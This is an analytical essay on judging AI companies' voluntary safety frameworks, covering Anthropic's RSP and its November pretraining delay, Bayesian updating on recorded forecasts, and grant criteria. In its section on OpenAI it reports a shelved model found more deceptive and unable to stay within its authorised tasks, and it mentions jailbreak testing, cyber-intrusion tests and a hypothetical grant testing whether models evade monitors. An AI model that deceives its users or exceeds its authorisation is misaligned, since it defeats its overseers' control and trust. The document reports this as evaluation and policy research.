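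He also reports drawbacks and failures, which counts in his favour. For example, the RSP led Anthropic to concentrate on preventing the theft of model weights, and he worries that the company therefore neglected more ordinary security improvements. An evaluator would have to subtract any such loss from the policy's benefits. However, a mixed verdict suits him better than either extreme, because he helped to develop the original idea and then led the effort to replace much of Anthropic's version.

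His claim that Anthropic would have needed "something very much like the RSP" is also hard to refute as worded. If another company achieved the same protection through an ordinary security plan with a deadline and an executive in charge, a defender could say that the plan was very much like the RSP. The claim needs a list of the features that would make a plan count as similar, such as publication and a link to capability thresholds.

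With such a list, outside testers could give the same experts the same number of hours to jailbreak each company's models. If a company without a comparable policy did as well as Anthropic, Karnofsky's claim would look much weaker. If Anthropic did better, the policy would be one possible reason, along with the company's staff, money and long-standing interest in safety. Williams and Freund note that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. If the RSP led competitors to strengthen their protections, the gap between Anthropic and those competitors would understate the RSP's effect.

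A comparison within Anthropic's own models might be more informative. The company aimed its strongest classifiers at chemical and biological weapons, so testers could compare those subjects with one the policy didn't cover, such as fraud. Suppose the share of successful attacks fell from 60% to 10% for biological weapons and from 60% to 40% for fraud. General improvements might account for 20 percentage points of the fall in both, and the policy for the other 30 points in biological weapons.

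That would still be an upper estimate. Anthropic's staff might have worried more about biological weapons than about fraud even without a policy, and the work on classifiers may have taken people away from preventing fraud. Old project proposals could help separate these explanations. If researchers asked for money for classifiers before September 2023, or gave reasons unrelated to the RSP, the policy deserves less credit. Karnofsky's claim is credible, but it will remain largely untested until someone outside the company sees such records.

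### Did company frameworks shape the laws?

Williams and Freund write that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, but they don't test this claim. The timing is consistent with the claim for the two American laws, which legislators passed after several companies had published frameworks. But the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before companies had published frameworks, so the frameworks could only have influenced later additions, such as the code of practice for general-purpose models.

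Karnofsky suggests how voluntary frameworks could lead to laws. In his experience, policymakers care a great deal about whether companies can follow a rule without losing much speed, so they find it easier to require what companies already do. This would explain why he sees much regulation that requires a company to have a policy, and none that comes close to requiring ambitious protections or a pause. But lobbying by companies could produce the same pattern. The frameworks and the laws could also have a common cause, because people who worried about AI were promoting both at the same time. METR, for example, said from the start that the voluntary policies would be practice for stricter rules.

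The baseline may also include a law, possibly a stronger one, because voluntary action can give a government a reason to avoid stronger measures. England's health secretary presented the Responsibility Deal as a way to make more progress at less cost than legislation. *Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England* (Hawkins and McCambridge, 2019) describes how the deal shaped alcohol policy in years when the government rejected stronger measures supported by evidence. Without company frameworks, California might have passed no law, the same law or a tougher one, and the frameworks would clearly deserve credit only in the first case.

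Evaluators could narrow this down by checking whose wording the drafters borrowed, whether early versions of the bill already required a safety plan, and whether undecided legislators mentioned existing company practice when explaining their votes. For future laws, an observer could list practices that the same campaigners recommend, some common among companies and others rare. If legislators adopted mainly the common ones, including some that companies lobbied against, that would support Karnofsky's explanation over the lobbying one.

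### Comparisons that are still possible

Evaluators cannot observe what would have happened without a given initiative, such as the 2023 White House commitments, but they can still make at least four useful comparisons.

| Comparison | What it could show | Main weakness | What to fix beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of adoption | Whether practices change soon after each company adopts a framework | Many companies adopted theirs around the same deadline | Which practices count, and how soon they must change |
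| Signatories and non-signatories | Whether signatories improve faster | Companies choose whether to sign | The companies and the measure |
| Plans recorded before signing | Which promised actions were new | Companies may leave things out | The plans themselves |
| Internal budgets | Whether the company moved money or staff | Companies can relabel spending | What counts as safety spending |

The evaluator has to choose the date from which changes count. Companies often negotiate a commitment for months and may start work before they sign, so counting from the signing date could miss a real effect. If she picks the date after seeing the data, she can probably find one that gives the result she wants.

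A researcher has similar freedom in choosing which non-signatories to compare with the signatories. Seventy-eight organisations joined the Responsibility Deal's 2012 salt pledge, while a number of large companies stayed out, according to *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and "Regulatory Scaffolding"*. A researcher could have made the pledge look better or worse by choosing which of those companies to include. There are so few AI developers that leaving out a single company could reverse the result.

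Budgets can reveal changes that companies don't advertise. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. An evaluator could then compare that minimum with what the company spent before. But spending is only an input, and Responsible Care shows that companies can adopt many management practices without polluting less than they otherwise would.

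An evaluator can make three of these comparisons years later, using old data, if she registers her choices before she looks at it. But a company's plans from before signing must be recorded at the time, because the company can't credibly reconstruct them later. They are also the most direct evidence of additionality. Before the next set of commitments, each company could deposit its existing safety plans with an independent archive, which would keep them confidential for two years and then let evaluators compare them with what the company did. A company that expected this might understate its plans to make later progress look new. The archive should therefore ask for documents the company wrote for other purposes, such as the hiring plan and budget its board approved before negotiations began.

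## How recorded predictions should change an observer's mind

An evaluator who finds that a safety framework changed very little still has to decide how far to lower her opinion of the company, or of similar promises by other companies. People usually decide this after the event, and they tend to conclude that they were right all along. A prediction recorded in advance makes that conclusion harder to reach, especially if the person making it also writes down how likely each result would be if her view is right and if it is wrong.

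### The likelihood ratio

Take a company that promises to pause development if its models become dangerous before its protections are ready. An observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the promise binds, meaning that the company would probably keep it even at great expense. Otherwise the promise is empty, and the company will almost always find a reason to carry on. The observer picks a date two years ahead and writes down how likely she thinks a costly pause is by then: 0.4 if the promise binds and 0.02 if it is empty. (All these numbers are invented.)

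When the date arrives, she applies Bayes' rule:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(result if the promise binds) / P(result if it is empty)

Statisticians call the fraction at the end the likelihood ratio. A belief of 50% means odds of 1 to 1. If the company has paused, the ratio is 0.4/0.02, or 20, so the odds become 20 to 1 and her belief that the promise binds rises to 95%. If it hasn't paused, the ratio is 0.6/0.98, or about 0.61, and her belief falls to 38%. A pause changes her belief much more because a company would rarely pause if its promise were empty, but it would probably not pause even if the promise were binding.

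She can improve on her 38% estimate by asking why there was no pause. Suppose she got her 0.4 by multiplying a 50% chance that the models become dangerous before the protections are ready by an 80% chance that a binding promise then leads to a pause. If the promise is empty, the chance of a pause in that situation is 4% instead of 80%.

| What happened by the date | Probability if the promise binds | Probability if it is empty | Belief afterwards that it binds |
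|---|---|---|---|
| Danger arose, costly pause | 0.40 | 0.02 | 95% |
| Danger arose, no pause | 0.10 | 0.48 | 17% |
| Danger never arose, no pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| No pause, and nobody knows whether danger arose | 0.60 | 0.98 | 38% |

If the danger arose, the lack of a pause should make the observer very sceptical of the company's promise. If it never arose, the company had no occasion to keep or break the promise, and she has learned nothing about whether it would keep it. So she also needs to record in advance how she will find out whether the danger arose.

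An observer can't just take a company's word on whether its models are dangerous. Suppose a company with a binding promise declares its models dangerous half the time, while one with an empty promise does so only a quarter of the time, because it interprets doubtful tests in its own favour. If a company makes no declaration, that is mild evidence that its promise is empty, and an observer who thought the promise was 50% likely to be binding should lower that to 40%.

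Before the date, the observer has a 79% chance of ending up at 38% and a 21% chance of ending up at 95%, which averages to the 50% she started with. If she is sure that the result will lower her trust in the company, she should lower it now rather than wait for the result, as people commonly do.

Two people can agree about an event and still disagree about its likelihood ratio. Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment in February 2026. A critic might put the probability of that withdrawal at 0.1 if the promise was binding and 0.6 if it was empty. A defender might say 0.4 and 0.6, because even a sincere company would probably rewrite its first draft. If both start at 50% that the promise was binding, the critic ends at 14% and the defender at 40%. The gap comes from their different views of how a sincere company behaves, which they could have argued about in 2023, when neither knew which answer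 would help their side.

### Excuses for failed forecasts

For some forecasts described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts on politics and economics how likely an outcome was if their own understanding of the situation was correct, and how likely it was if a rival view was correct. Once the outcome was known, he asked how confident they were in their understanding. Experts whose forecasts had failed changed their minds much less than their earlier estimates implied they should.

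Tetlock listed the reasons they gave. Each has an obvious counterpart in the dispute over Anthropic's RSP, though the wording on the right is invented.

| Excuse | How it might sound in AI governance |
|---|---|
| The conditions for the forecast never held | "Anthropic would have paused, but its models never got dangerous enough." |
| An outside event interfered | "The policy would have worked if the government had followed up with regulation." |
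| It almost happened | "The leadership came very close to pausing." |
| Only the timing was wrong | "Give it another year." |
| Nobody can predict such things | "AI moves too fast for anyone to have foreseen this." |
| It was the right mistake to make | "It was safer to trust Anthropic too little than too much." |
| Unlikely things sometimes happen | "I only said it was 90% likely." |

Some of these excuses are true. Tetlock's experts revealed their bias by using them selectively. Those whose forecasts had succeeded rarely volunteered that they had almost been wrong, or had been right by luck. It can be hard to tell an excuse from an honest explanation. During the RSP dispute, Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman wrote in a comment, quoted by Mowshowitz, that the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like" for policy and coordination. He was admitting an error, but also attributing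 the failure of the earlier approach to outside events.

A forecaster can deal with most excuses for a failed forecast by deciding in advance which ones she will accept. If she would excuse a failure because the models never became dangerous, the criterion should say that the forecast is void in that case. The excuse that a 90% forecast sometimes fails is reasonable for one forecast, so people who make only one prediction about one company can always use it. It is not reasonable for a long series. Someone who makes ten independent forecasts at 90% should expect about one to fail, and if her 90% is accurate, three or more will fail only about 7% of the time.

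### The market on an Anthropic pause

In the early arguments over the RSP, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic predicted a substantial chance that the company's commitments would at some point force it to pause. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong opened a prediction market on the question, where people bet on the outcome and the price serves as a rough estimate of its probability. By 1 April 2026, according to Mowshowitz, the price was about 0%, even though AI capabilities had grown rapidly and Anthropic was arguably in the lead.

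The market turned a disagreement into a question that other people could bet on, as a registration should. But the April price is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic had withdrawn its pause commitment five weeks earlier, so the commitment could no longer force a pause. A price of 10% in 2024 would have been more informative. Traders would then have been estimating the chance that three things would all happen: the models would become dangerous before the protections were ready, Anthropic would still have the commitment by then, and it would honour it. If each had a probability of 50%, the price should be about 12%, so a low price would not necessarily mean that traders thought Anthropic was dishonest.

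Habryka could have separated these possibilities with three markets on whether Anthropic would weaken the commitment before the end of 2026, whether its models would meet the conditions for a pause, and whether it would pause if they did. The critics would clearly have won the first. The third would have been void, so nobody could have claimed it as a victory.

The exact question also affects how traders should treat the delay Anthropic announced in November. If the question is whether Anthropic pauses for at least a month, a six-week delay might be enough. If it is whether the company's commitments force it to pause, as Mowshowitz describes it, a voluntary delay of any length doesn't count.

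In July 2024, about nineteen months before Anthropic dropped the pause, Hermle and Leicht predicted that companies would discard policies of this kind. A written prediction deserves more credit than a remembered one, but someone still has to decide what counts as discarding a policy. Anthropic still has an RSP, and by its own account the policy has become stricter in some respects. The prediction has so far failed at Anthropic if discarding a policy means abandoning the document, but it came true if discarding means abandoning the part that would burden the company most. The second reading is more natural in an argument about whether such policies can hold under pressure, but the first is easier to check.

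Mowshowitz also left a record, because he had bet against a pause in Habryka's market. Mikhail Samin published *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy* in November 2025, three months before version 3.0. The title commits him to a view of the company, but "untrustworthy" could mean many failures, so a reader would need to check which ones he expected before giving him credit for this one.

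### Yudkowsky and the missing record

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, said of version 3.0 of the RSP that he would feel betrayed if he had ever had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy. In remarks that Mowshowitz reproduces, he asked people to notice that he had been right to call it empty, and not to be surprised in the same direction every time.

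A reader on LessWrong asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty in advance. The reader had looked for a written source and found only statements that came close. In one post, Yudkowsky had seemed to give Anthropic slight credit for testing its models continuously as they grew more capable. The research institute he co-founded had published papers arguing that tests of AI models cannot prove them safe. But the reader pointed out that a policy can be insufficient without being empty, just as a vegan diet won't end animal suffering but still does something.

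Habryka replied that he had heard Yudkowsky make several predictions of this kind to Anthropic staff in 2024, during a long conversation at a conference. He said more than thirty people were in the room and many of them could probably confirm it. He thought it odd to dismiss a prediction made loudly in front of so many people, since most predictions are never better recorded than that. He conceded that his testimony alone was weak evidence, but said that two or three more witnesses would make it much stronger.

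The reader partly agreed. Those who had been in the room should certainly change their minds, and public testimony from several of them would count as evidence. But two years later, ten witnesses would each remember a slightly different prediction, and few would recall how confident Yudkowsky had been or what else he predicted that day. The reader added that it is polite to accept someone's claim that he never believed in the RSP, but that he needs better evidence if he wants others to trust his forecasts more.

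Habryka's evidence seems to give much stronger support to the claim that Yudkowsky expected the RSP to fail than to a claim about his general accuracy. Suppose someone makes twenty predictions in conversation, each with an even chance of coming true. About ten will come true, and friends can truthfully testify to all of them. A skilled forecaster might have fifteen successes, but an audience that hears about only one can't tell the two forecasters apart, because either would almost certainly have a success to report and the likelihood ratio is therefore close to one.

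Yudkowsky offered a rule for checking his record, which was to "tally only how things *end up*" and not to count a promise that a company hasn't yet had to keep. The second half is sensible, because an untested promise is like the row of the table in which the danger never arose. But the rule sets no date for judging how things ended up, so a cynic can dismiss every encouraging event as not yet final while counting a broken promise immediately. The tally will then tend to favour the cynic even if companies keep half of their promises. Yudkowsky's advice against being surprised repeatedly in one direction is good for everyone, including people who expect every company to fail.

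The lack of records weakens the case against Anthropic in another way. Ruben Bloom, who also works on LessWrong, recalled employees telling him in 2022 that Anthropic was committed to not pushing forward the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic later did push it forward, and Mowshowitz sees the retreat from the RSP as the second case of the same behaviour. If the two broken promises were independent evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of one third, together they would lower an observer's credence from 50% to 10%. But Habryka says most of the evidence for the first promise is private, whereas for the RSP "we have great receipts". An outsider who isn't sure anyone made the first promise should give that episode a ratio closer to 1. Bloom can reasonably be more suspicious, because employees told him about the commitment directly.

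### The November delay

On 1 April 2026, Mowshowitz promised to admit that he was wrong about Anthropic if the company paused "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly". He asked readers to remind him if he forgot.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that might have met those terms. News outlets disagreed about what had stopped. Eadicicco reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models, and AppleInsider's *Anthropic pauses advanced AI model release to enhance safety & security* (2026) also described a release pause. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, called it a training delay. The essay supports Lotz's description. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed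 the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Delaying it delays scaling as well as release, so it comes closer to what Anthropic promised in 2023 than a pause in releases alone.

Amodei said the delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, and the security of its weights. He said that no safety incident had prompted the decision. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Amodei named no test for whether that progress was satisfactory.

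The company took other steps at the same time. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reported that it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from its model-building teams. As an experiment, the company would wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

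#### "Pause"

Anthropic stopped one activity for one model. Its researchers could keep improving existing models and looking for better training methods. Amodei did not present this as a pause in AI development, and wrote in the same essay that stopping or pausing development was "both infeasible and undesirable".

The 2023 RSP referred to pausing "the scaling", and a delayed pretraining run fits that phrase fairly well. Requiring Anthropic to shut down all research would be unfair, since its critics had long discussed pauses in scaling.

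It is harder to tell whether Anthropic had ever planned to start in November. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would now use its computing power for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside would probably expose it. That is somewhat reassuring, but employees are less likely to report a flattering description of an ordinary schedule than an outright lie. A training plan dated before the decision would show whether the company had intended to start then.

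#### "Extended"

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that standard, Anthropic might be giving up a large part of its lead. But large projects often slip by six weeks for ordinary reasons, and the delay is shorter than the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

Mowshowitz spoke of an "extended" pause, which most people would probably take to mean one noticeably longer than a normal interruption. Six weeks is a doubtful case, and three months would be much clearer. Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would probably take many years of slower development, but Mowshowitz did not say that a pause had to be long enough to make AI safe. In early December the delay hasn't reached its minimum length, so anyone who counts it as extended is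 also predicting that Anthropic will complete it.

#### "Costly"

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the stock market opened after the announcement, Nolan reported. The rise suggests that shareholders did not expect a serious loss, but it doesn't show that the pause did the company no harm. Investors might have liked the proposals for regulation, or responded to rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough against encryption. The rise also doesn't measure the revenue and research that the company gave up.

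Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay to pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues, though Lifland thought this was a slight underestimate. The estimated effect was larger if Anthropic also waited 14 days before using each new model for research. Keeping up that wait throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Nobody can later check these estimates directly against events, because they compare a modelled world with the policy to one without it. They still give a reason to doubt that a six-week delay sets Anthropic back six weeks.

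Moving more than 100 people away from building models is probably the larger sacrifice, and a commenter rightly objected to judging the announcement by the delay alone. But Mowshowitz's terms require the pause itself to be a sacrifice. He also knew that Anthropic sometimes made sacrifices. In October, he wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the company did things he appreciated, "including at substantial cost". A sacrifice he had already seen the company make should surprise him less than one he had thought it would refuse to make.

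On the evidence available in early December, the delay counts as a pause in a narrow sense, but it is not yet extended, and nobody has shown that it is importantly costly. So Mowshowitz doesn't owe anyone an admission yet, though a longer delay could change that.

### How far should the delay move a sceptic?

The delay still has some value as evidence, even though it didn't meet Mowshowitz's terms. Suppose a sceptic thought in October that there was a 20% chance that Anthropic would make a serious sacrifice for safety when its competitors did not. If the announcement counted as the costly pause in the first illustration, with a likelihood ratio of 20, her belief would rise to 83%. But a company unwilling to make serious sacrifices could also announce a six-week delay to one training run. If she puts the probability of such an announcement at 0.4 for a willing company and 0.15 for an unwilling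 one, the ratio is about 2.7 and her belief rises to 40%. Which of the two figures she reaches depends entirely on how she interprets "costly".

The pressure on Anthropic and Amodei's earlier statements make the announcement easier to explain without assuming that the company was willing to sacrifice much. Nolan reported that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, that several prominent safety researchers had broken with it, and that a coalition had declared that it was not a safe AI lab. Even an unwilling company would have had good reason to announce something under that pressure. Amodei (2026) had also argued publicly in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that developers had to slow the pace at which they improved their models, so he would have looked inconsistent if he had done nothing.

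That September essay can also count in his favour. It set out a plan with three steps: evaluators inside companies, cooperation between governments and industry on the pace of development, and coordination between the United States and China. In his November summary of the plan, no step required Anthropic to delay a training run by itself, but Anthropic did so without an incident forcing it to.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was unimpressed by how little the company would slow down. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50. He now thought 85 was closer. He calculated that even if it took six more generations of Claude to reach an AI that nobody could stop, waiting 14 days for each would delay it by only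 84 days. This is a strong objection to the policy if one shares his view of the danger. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's sincerity, because a sincere company that thinks the risk manageable might also choose 14 days. Both the company he fears and the one Amodei describes could have written Amodei's essay, so the likelihood ratio for this part is close to 1.

Mowshowitz responded on 2 December in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He repeated that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't, and he called what the company regards as the top standard of safety "woefully inadequate". The next day, in *AI #197* (2026), he noted that the company had taken some steps unilaterally. These remarks fit his general view of Anthropic, but they don't apply the test he set in April. An observer can judge the company's safety standard inadequate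 and still conclude that the company made a costly pause.

He could still make the test more precise before January, while the length of the delay is unknown. With invented thresholds, it might read:

> I will say I was wrong if all three of these conditions are met by 31 March 2027. A document written before the decision shows that Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining in November 2026. The run began at least three months later than planned. Someone outside the company confirms that Anthropic did not use most of the computing power set aside for the run to make other models more capable.

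The third condition would once have been nearly impossible to check, but Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. They could look at the plan and the computing records without publishing either. Because the test would be stricter than the original, Mowshowitz would have to show that he was clarifying his terms and not making them impossible to meet. He could do that by also reporting his verdict under the April wording.

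He should also say what he will conclude if the delay ends after exactly six weeks. The simplest answer is to move his belief part of the way. Someone who promises to admit error only when the evidence is strong may ignore all weaker evidence, but five independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would together outweigh one with a ratio of 20.

### Two decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, looks more expensive than Anthropic's delay. Reuters reported the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI acted in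 the spirit of its Preparedness Framework, but the framework's phrase "sufficiently minimize" gave outsiders no pass mark for predicting or checking the decision. The decision is still evidence that alignment tests can stop a launch. It would be stronger evidence if the failing model had been a good product, because customers don't want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and a company with no interest in catastrophic risk might have shelved it too. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the failure delayed its flagship line by only weeks. Published scores for both models on the same tests would show whether the successor met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed.

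OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity had a clearer rule, which required the company to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI gave this rating to both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The UK AI Security Institute supported the rating in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), after both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with their safeguards off and nobody defending the network. A sceptic might have predicted that OpenAI would never use its highest rating, since doing so could require it to stop development, and that prediction failed. Releasing GPT-6.2 Astra did not necessarily break the rule, because the framework allows development to resume once the safeguards are specified. OpenAI followed the rule only if it specified them before continuing development, so the date of those specifications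 matters more than the release date. The rating is also weaker evidence of restraint if OpenAI already knew that it could meet the conditions quickly, because it would then have expected little delay.

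## How funders can set criteria before making a grant

An outside observer can only watch what OpenAI or Anthropic does with its safety framework. A funder has more influence because it chooses which projects to fund and can attach conditions to the money, including agreed criteria for success. But when it later decides whether to renew a grant, it is also judging its own earlier decision to fund the project.

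Muehlhauser (2016), in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, explained that a grant decision depends on guesses about what will happen with and without the grant. The guess about what will happen without it is the funder's baseline, and a criterion such as "the group publishes its report" doesn't test that guess.

### Predictions at Open Philanthropy

The best-documented practice comes from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving. It began recording numerical forecasts about its grants in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. That year it funded a new research centre at Berkeley and published its forecast in *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*. It estimated a 50% chance that in two years the centre would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a "reasonably good reputation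 in the field" according to at least one of the funder's technical advisers. Anyone with the accounts could check the spending, but the reputation test needed the approval of only one adviser picked by the funder.

*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes how the system works. A staff member who recommends a grant writes an internal case for it, with an optional section for predictions. Each prediction has an event, a probability and a date. The same person usually scores it later as true, false or not assessed, often when the grant comes up for renewal.

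Staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022, and 1,345 of them had come due. Of those, staff had scored 743 as true or false, marked 115 as not assessed and left 487 overdue. Some predictions were easy to check, such as a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK. Others depended on the funder's own opinion, such as an 80% chance that it would want to renew the grant.

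A forecaster is well calibrated if events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Open Philanthropy's staff were reasonably well calibrated except when they were almost certain. They rated only eight events above 90%, and slightly more than half of those, about five, happened. If each event had a 90% chance, five or fewer would happen about 4% of the time. But Prieto looked at ten bands, and the chance of at least one surprise that large among ten is about a third. He warned that he had formed all his hypotheses after looking at the data.

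### The Brier score

A Brier score is the average squared gap between the probabilities someone stated and what happened, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

If a grant officer gives a 70% chance that a group will publish its tests by December, and it does, she scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it doesn't, she scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 each time.

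Open Philanthropy's average was 0.217. A forecaster who said 70% every time and was right 70% of the time would score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, which is about the same.

Staff were mostly well calibrated but weak on resolution, which means giving high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. About half of the scored predictions came true, so an officer could have been well calibrated by saying 50% every time, but that wouldn't have helped anyone choose between projects. Prieto put the funder's resolution at 0.037, out of a maximum of 0.25. He reported Muehlhauser's guess that the cause was lack of effort, since staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes. Better forecasts would take time away from investigating grants, and Prieto wasn't sure they would be worth it.

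Scoring the 487 overdue predictions could also change the result. If they averaged 0.30, the overall figure would rise to 0.25, no better than guessing. Officers mostly scored their own predictions, so an outsider could check for bias by rescoring a random tenth of the 743 scored predictions, about 75.

Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers still often make such predictions, but it doesn't appear to have published a newer analysis of their accuracy. On 30 March 2026 it closed its separate Forecasting Fund, which supported forecasting research and tools, though it still makes some forecasting grants through other funds.

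### GiveWell's forecasts and lookbacks

GiveWell, which directs donations mainly to global health programmes, publishes forecasts on its grant pages before the results are known. Its *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reported on 198 resolved forecasts out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023. Researchers' forecasts were slightly too low for events they thought unlikely and slightly too high for those they thought likely. For example, events given a 10–20% chance had an average forecast of 17% and happened 25% of the time.

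Some forecasts couldn't be scored on time because they depended on work GiveWell hadn't done. In January 2022, it gave a 60% chance that its estimate of a water programme's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level by April 2023. By then, it didn't have enough new data to update the estimate. If a criterion depends on the funder's own later analysis, the funder has to schedule that analysis too.

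GiveWell also began comparing its original estimates for whole grants with new ones made two or three years later. *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) covered two grants in Nigeria. GiveWell had expected a $17 million grant for vaccination incentives to prevent about 4,300 deaths, and now estimated 7,900, mainly because the cost per child had halved. For a vitamin A programme, the estimate fell from 2,200 deaths prevented to 450. GiveWell now thought that fewer children lacked vitamin A and that more would have received supplements anyway, and a criterion that counted supplements delivered would have missed both problems.

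These are revised estimates, not counts of lives saved, and GiveWell corrected the page within two weeks because of errors in its analysis. But the lookbacks have affected later decisions. According to GiveWell's *May 2026 Updates* (2026), GiveWell renewed its support for fortified flour with $10 million after a lookback found that a 2021 grant had done far better than expected. GiveWell admitted in *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) that it had not always done such reviews as well as it should have.

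### Paying for results

A funder can also tie payment to the criteria. With milestone payments, it releases the grant in instalments, each when the grantee completes an agreed step. Payment by results usually ties the money to a measured quantity, such as the number of births that a trained midwife attends. As Clist's *Payment by Results in Development Aid* explains, this passes the risk of failure from the donor to the recipient.

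Nigeria tried payment by results in health care between 2013 and 2018. *Effect of performance-based financing on health service delivery* (Sato and Belel, 2020) compared health facilities in Adamawa state that received performance payments with others that received funding without performance conditions. Performance payments increased most of the services measured, including antenatal visits and births attended by skilled staff. Both groups received money, so the difference is better evidence about the payment conditions than a comparison with unfunded facilities would have been. But more visits don't necessarily mean healthier mothers, and the figures came from the facilities' monthly data.

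The known danger is that grantees pursue whatever the funder pays for. *Cost–effectiveness of results-based financing, Zambia* describes a similar scheme in which facilities could spend up to 60% of their incentive money on staff bonuses, which gave employees a personal reason to raise the numbers. Dijkstra (2023), in *Payment by Results in Aid*, found mixed evidence that such schemes work. Studies that reported on unintended effects often found at least one. Schemes that didn't explicitly target poor people often increased inequality, because providers could pick the people who were easiest to serve.

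Clist and Dercon (2014), in *12 Principles for Payment By Results (PbR) In International Development*, warned that payment by results in the wrong setting performs worse than other contracts. AI policy is probably such a setting. If a funder paid an advocacy group for each bill that used its wording, the group would earn the most by offering harmless wording to many legislators. A small group also can't pay salaries with money that arrives only if a law passes. Milestone payments make more sense for steps the group controls, such as publishing a test. The funder can still record a prediction about the law without tying payment to it.

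### A registration for a model-testing grant

An invented example is a $1.5 million grant, running from January 2027 to December 2028, to a group that tests whether AI models can evade the systems that monitor them. The funder and the group might agree on these terms before any money moves:

| | What must happen | By | Funder's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First output | The group publishes its test and results for three models from different developers | 31 December 2027 | 85% |
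| Second output | An outside team, paid by the funder, repeats the test on one of these models and gets a score within five percentage points | 30 June 2028 | 70% |
| Outcome | A developer delays a release or adds a safeguard, and confirms that an outside test of monitoring was a reason | 31 December 2028 | 25% |

> The judge will be a named academic who takes no money from the funder, the group or any AI developer. The judge may see confidential evidence. If the evidence is unclear, the item counts as missed. The funder will not renew the grant if the group misses the second output, but missing only the outcome will not end the funding.

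This gives the funder a 30% chance of having to stop. A rule with a 1% chance of taking effect would hardly constrain anybody. The rule depends on the second output because a result that another team can't reproduce is a good reason to stop, even if a developer has already acted on it.

The funder should also write down how likely the outcome would be without the grant. If it estimates 10%, it is crediting the grant with raising the probability by 15 percentage points, at $100,000 per point, and can compare that figure with other proposals. Nobody can score the 10% estimate later, but a colleague can challenge it before the grant is made, for example by pointing to another group already building the same test.

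The group should also give its own probability of meeting each target. Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, argues in *AI governance work needs much better monitoring* that this deters both overclaiming and choosing easy targets. Fundraisers may promise impressive milestones, but the staff who do the work often sound less confident when they have to give a percentage. If a group gives every target a 95% chance, the funder should ask whether those targets matter.

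Lewars estimates that a monitoring plan should take a grantee about half a day. A commenter with experience inside such an organisation replied that it usually takes longer, even for one funder, and becomes extremely time-consuming when several funders each negotiate their own indicators. Both suggested that funders could reduce this burden by sharing one registration.

### When success is rare and late

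Policy work may achieve nothing for years and then matter enormously. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* opens with the example of a task force on nuclear proliferation that the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded as the Soviet Union was breaking up. The task force produced an influential report on the control of Soviet nuclear weapons. A funder that looked only for quick, predictable results might not have funded it. But people remember this task force because it succeeded, and we can learn little from it about how many similar projects failed.

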